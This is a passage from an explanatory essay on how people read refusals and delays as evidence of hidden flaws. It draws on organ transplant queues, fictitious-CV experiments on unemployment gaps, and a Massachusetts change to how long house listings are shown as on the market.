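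The simulation also assumes that patients who don't know their place in the queue act as if they were first. A careful patient would realize that her choice matters only if everyone ahead of her refuses the kidney, and would treat those refusals as some evidence against it even without seeing the queue. Most people in Esponda and Vespa's voting experiment failed to reason this way, so hiding the queue might still work roughly as simulated, but only because patients overlook this evidence.

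The order of the queue also affects how much patients can learn. If the patients most likely to accept go first, their refusals are stronger evidence to later patients that a lung is poor. In the simulations, 46% of lungs are accepted under this order, compared with 49% if the patients least likely to accept go first. But the average benefit per transplant is 2.75 instead of 1.48, because the lungs go to patients who value them more. An order chosen to make refusals uninformative can therefore send organs to patients who benefit less from them.

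### Invented job applicants

Employers often know things about an applicant that researchers don't, such as the quality of her past jobs. But if researchers invent the applicant, they know everything on her CV and can choose the length of her unemployment at random. *Nonemployment stigma as rational herding* (Oberholzer-Gee, 2008) reports an early experiment of this kind, with 628 applications to Swiss employers. An applicant who had been out of work for two and a half years was almost 50 percentage points less likely to get an interview than one who had a job.

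Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo (2013), in *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions*, ran a much larger version in the 100 biggest American metropolitan areas. They sent 12,054 CVs to 3,040 advertised jobs in sales, customer service and office administration. About a quarter of the applicants had a job, and the rest had been unemployed for between 1 and 36 months. The share invited to interview fell from about 7% after one month of unemployment to 4% after eight, then stayed roughly level. That drop of about 45% is larger than the 33% gap between applicants with white-sounding and black-sounding names in a well-known earlier experiment.

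The researchers assigned the gaps at random, so employers must have responded to the gaps themselves rather than to hidden differences between applicants. But they may not have taken a gap to mean that others had rejected the applicant. They may have thought her skills had faded, or preferred whoever had been out of work for the shortest time.

Kroft and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by comparing cities. A gap in employment is stronger evidence of earlier rejections where jobs are plentiful, because where jobs are scarce, good workers also stay unemployed for a long time. Similarly, silence was stronger evidence against the house when the three people were more likely to have had the chance to buy it. If employers worry only about fading skills, and skills fade equally fast everywhere, the penalty for a gap shouldn't depend on the local job market. If they just prefer the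 most recently unemployed, a gap should matter less where jobs are plentiful, because fewer people compete for each job.

The results favour the explanation that employers draw inferences from other employers' behaviour. Long gaps hurt applicants most in cities with low unemployment. In a city whose unemployment rate was one standard deviation above average, the estimated effect almost disappeared. The researchers couldn't randomise job market conditions, but the pattern remained when they allowed for differences between cities in income, education and industry. The explanation fits less well with the finding that applicants who had a job got fewer invitations than those who had just lost one. If employers treat unemployment as a bad sign, a recent job loss should look worse than having a job.

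The effect of a gap may also depend on the type of applicant. Farber, Silverman and von Wachter (2016) found no relationship between the length of unemployment and invitations to interview among experienced, college-educated women applying for administrative jobs. The invented applicants in the study by Kroft and colleagues were 27 years old on average, with about five years' experience. Employers may rely more on a gap when they know little else about an applicant, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

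In *Statistical Discrimination and Duration Dependence in the Job Finding Rate*, Jarosch and Pilossoph build a model that reproduces the steep fall in interview invitations but find only modest effects on people's chances of getting work. An applicant who is denied an interview loses a job only if the employer would have hired her after meeting her. If employers mostly deny interviews to people they would have rejected later anyway, this does little additional harm.

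### When houses lost their false listing dates

Before April 2006, a seller in Massachusetts could withdraw a house that wasn't selling and list it again at once, which reset its listed time to zero. Critics compared this to winding back the odometer on a used car. The state's main listing service then began to show the total time on the market, including for houses already on sale, without warning their owners. Neighbouring Rhode Island kept the old rule. *Days on Market and Home Sales* (Tucker, Zhang and Zhu, 2012) compared houses in 20 towns near the border.

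The average time on the market shown for the Massachusetts houses already on sale jumped from 125 to 211 days. Compared with similar Rhode Island houses, they then sold for about $16,000 less on average, or roughly 5% of the price. New flaws can't explain the drop, because nothing else about the houses had changed. Houses that had been for sale longer than average lost between $20,000 and $32,000, depending on the method. An earlier version of the study, Tucker, Zhang and Zhu (2009), covered only single-family homes and put the average loss at around $11,000.

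Tucker and colleagues looked at where the losses occurred to test whether buyers avoided older listings simply because property websites put new ones at the top. The losses were concentrated in towns with older houses or a higher flood risk, where buyers have more reason to worry about hidden damage. They were also concentrated in towns where houses usually sold quickly, with almost no effect elsewhere. In the CV experiment, a long gap also counted against applicants most where a good one would soon have found work. In both markets, people seem to treat silence as a worse sign when they would expect a good house or applicant to get an offer quickly.

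But a long wait can lower a house's price for other reasons. A buyer who is sure the roof is sound may still offer less for a house that has been on sale for seven months because she thinks the owner is desperate. The results by town make it less likely that this explains the whole effect, but they don't rule it out. The price comparison covers only the houses that sold, about 37% of those on the market when the rule changed. The time shown had no clear effect on whether a house sold at all.

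Buyers also seem to have misjudged what the old listings meant. If they had known how often sellers reset the date, they would have been suspicious of every apparently new listing, and the new rule should have raised the price of houses that really were new by enough to roughly offset the losses on the others. The actual gain was smaller and less certain. In a postal survey, only 27 of 43 homeowners knew that relisting a house reset its time on the market. This suggests that many buyers had taken the listed time at face value, but only 1% of the homeowners who received the survey answered it.

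Sellers adapted as Taylor's model predicts. Later buyers can blame a slow sale on a high asking price only if they can find out what that price was. In towns without searchable price histories, Massachusetts sellers responded to the new rule by cutting their initial asking prices by about $32,000 relative to Rhode Island, while in towns with searchable histories they raised them by about $5,000. Houses listed after the change showed no clear overall loss in sale price.

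Long waits can also result from the way people search. Smith's *The Short and the Long of It* (2026) is about stock-flow matching, in which buyers who have already looked through the existing houses wait for new ones. An old listing then depends on newly arrived buyers, so it may sell slowly even if nobody thinks worse of it. Smith finds that as the American housing market recovered from its slump, quick sales became more likely and their prices rose faster than those of slow sales. This could also mean that buyers are more suspicious of slow sales in a good market.

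### Which evidence isolates inference from silence?

The CV experiment is the most convincing on hidden flaws, because the researchers controlled everything employers saw. But employers didn't know whether anyone had turned the applicant down, so the evidence that they inferred earlier rejections comes from the comparison between cities. The change in listing rules is nearly as good on hidden flaws and shows the effect on real sales, but it can't fully separate doubts about the house from a stronger bargaining position.

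In organ queues, by contrast, patients know that the people ahead of them refused, but researchers can't vary the number of refusals independently of the organ's quality, so the results depend more on the models. Doval and colleagues mention a 2020 study by De Mel and others that disagrees with Zhang's findings. It concludes that ending this kind of learning between transplant centres wouldn't greatly reduce the number of discarded organs.

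Patients' health after a transplant can also help show whether earlier refusals were justified. Most of the medical studies that Doval and colleagues cite find that organs accepted late in the queue do no worse, once researchers allow for which centre accepted them. Many of the refusals may therefore have been unnecessary, but the studies leave out organs that everyone refused, and the centres that accept late offers tend to be more experienced at judging them. Medical researchers have therefore called for a randomised trial in which some centres wouldn't see their patients' places in the queue. If both groups of centres received similar organs, hidden flaws couldn't explain a difference in how many they accepted, and patients' later health would show whether the additional transplants were worthwhile.
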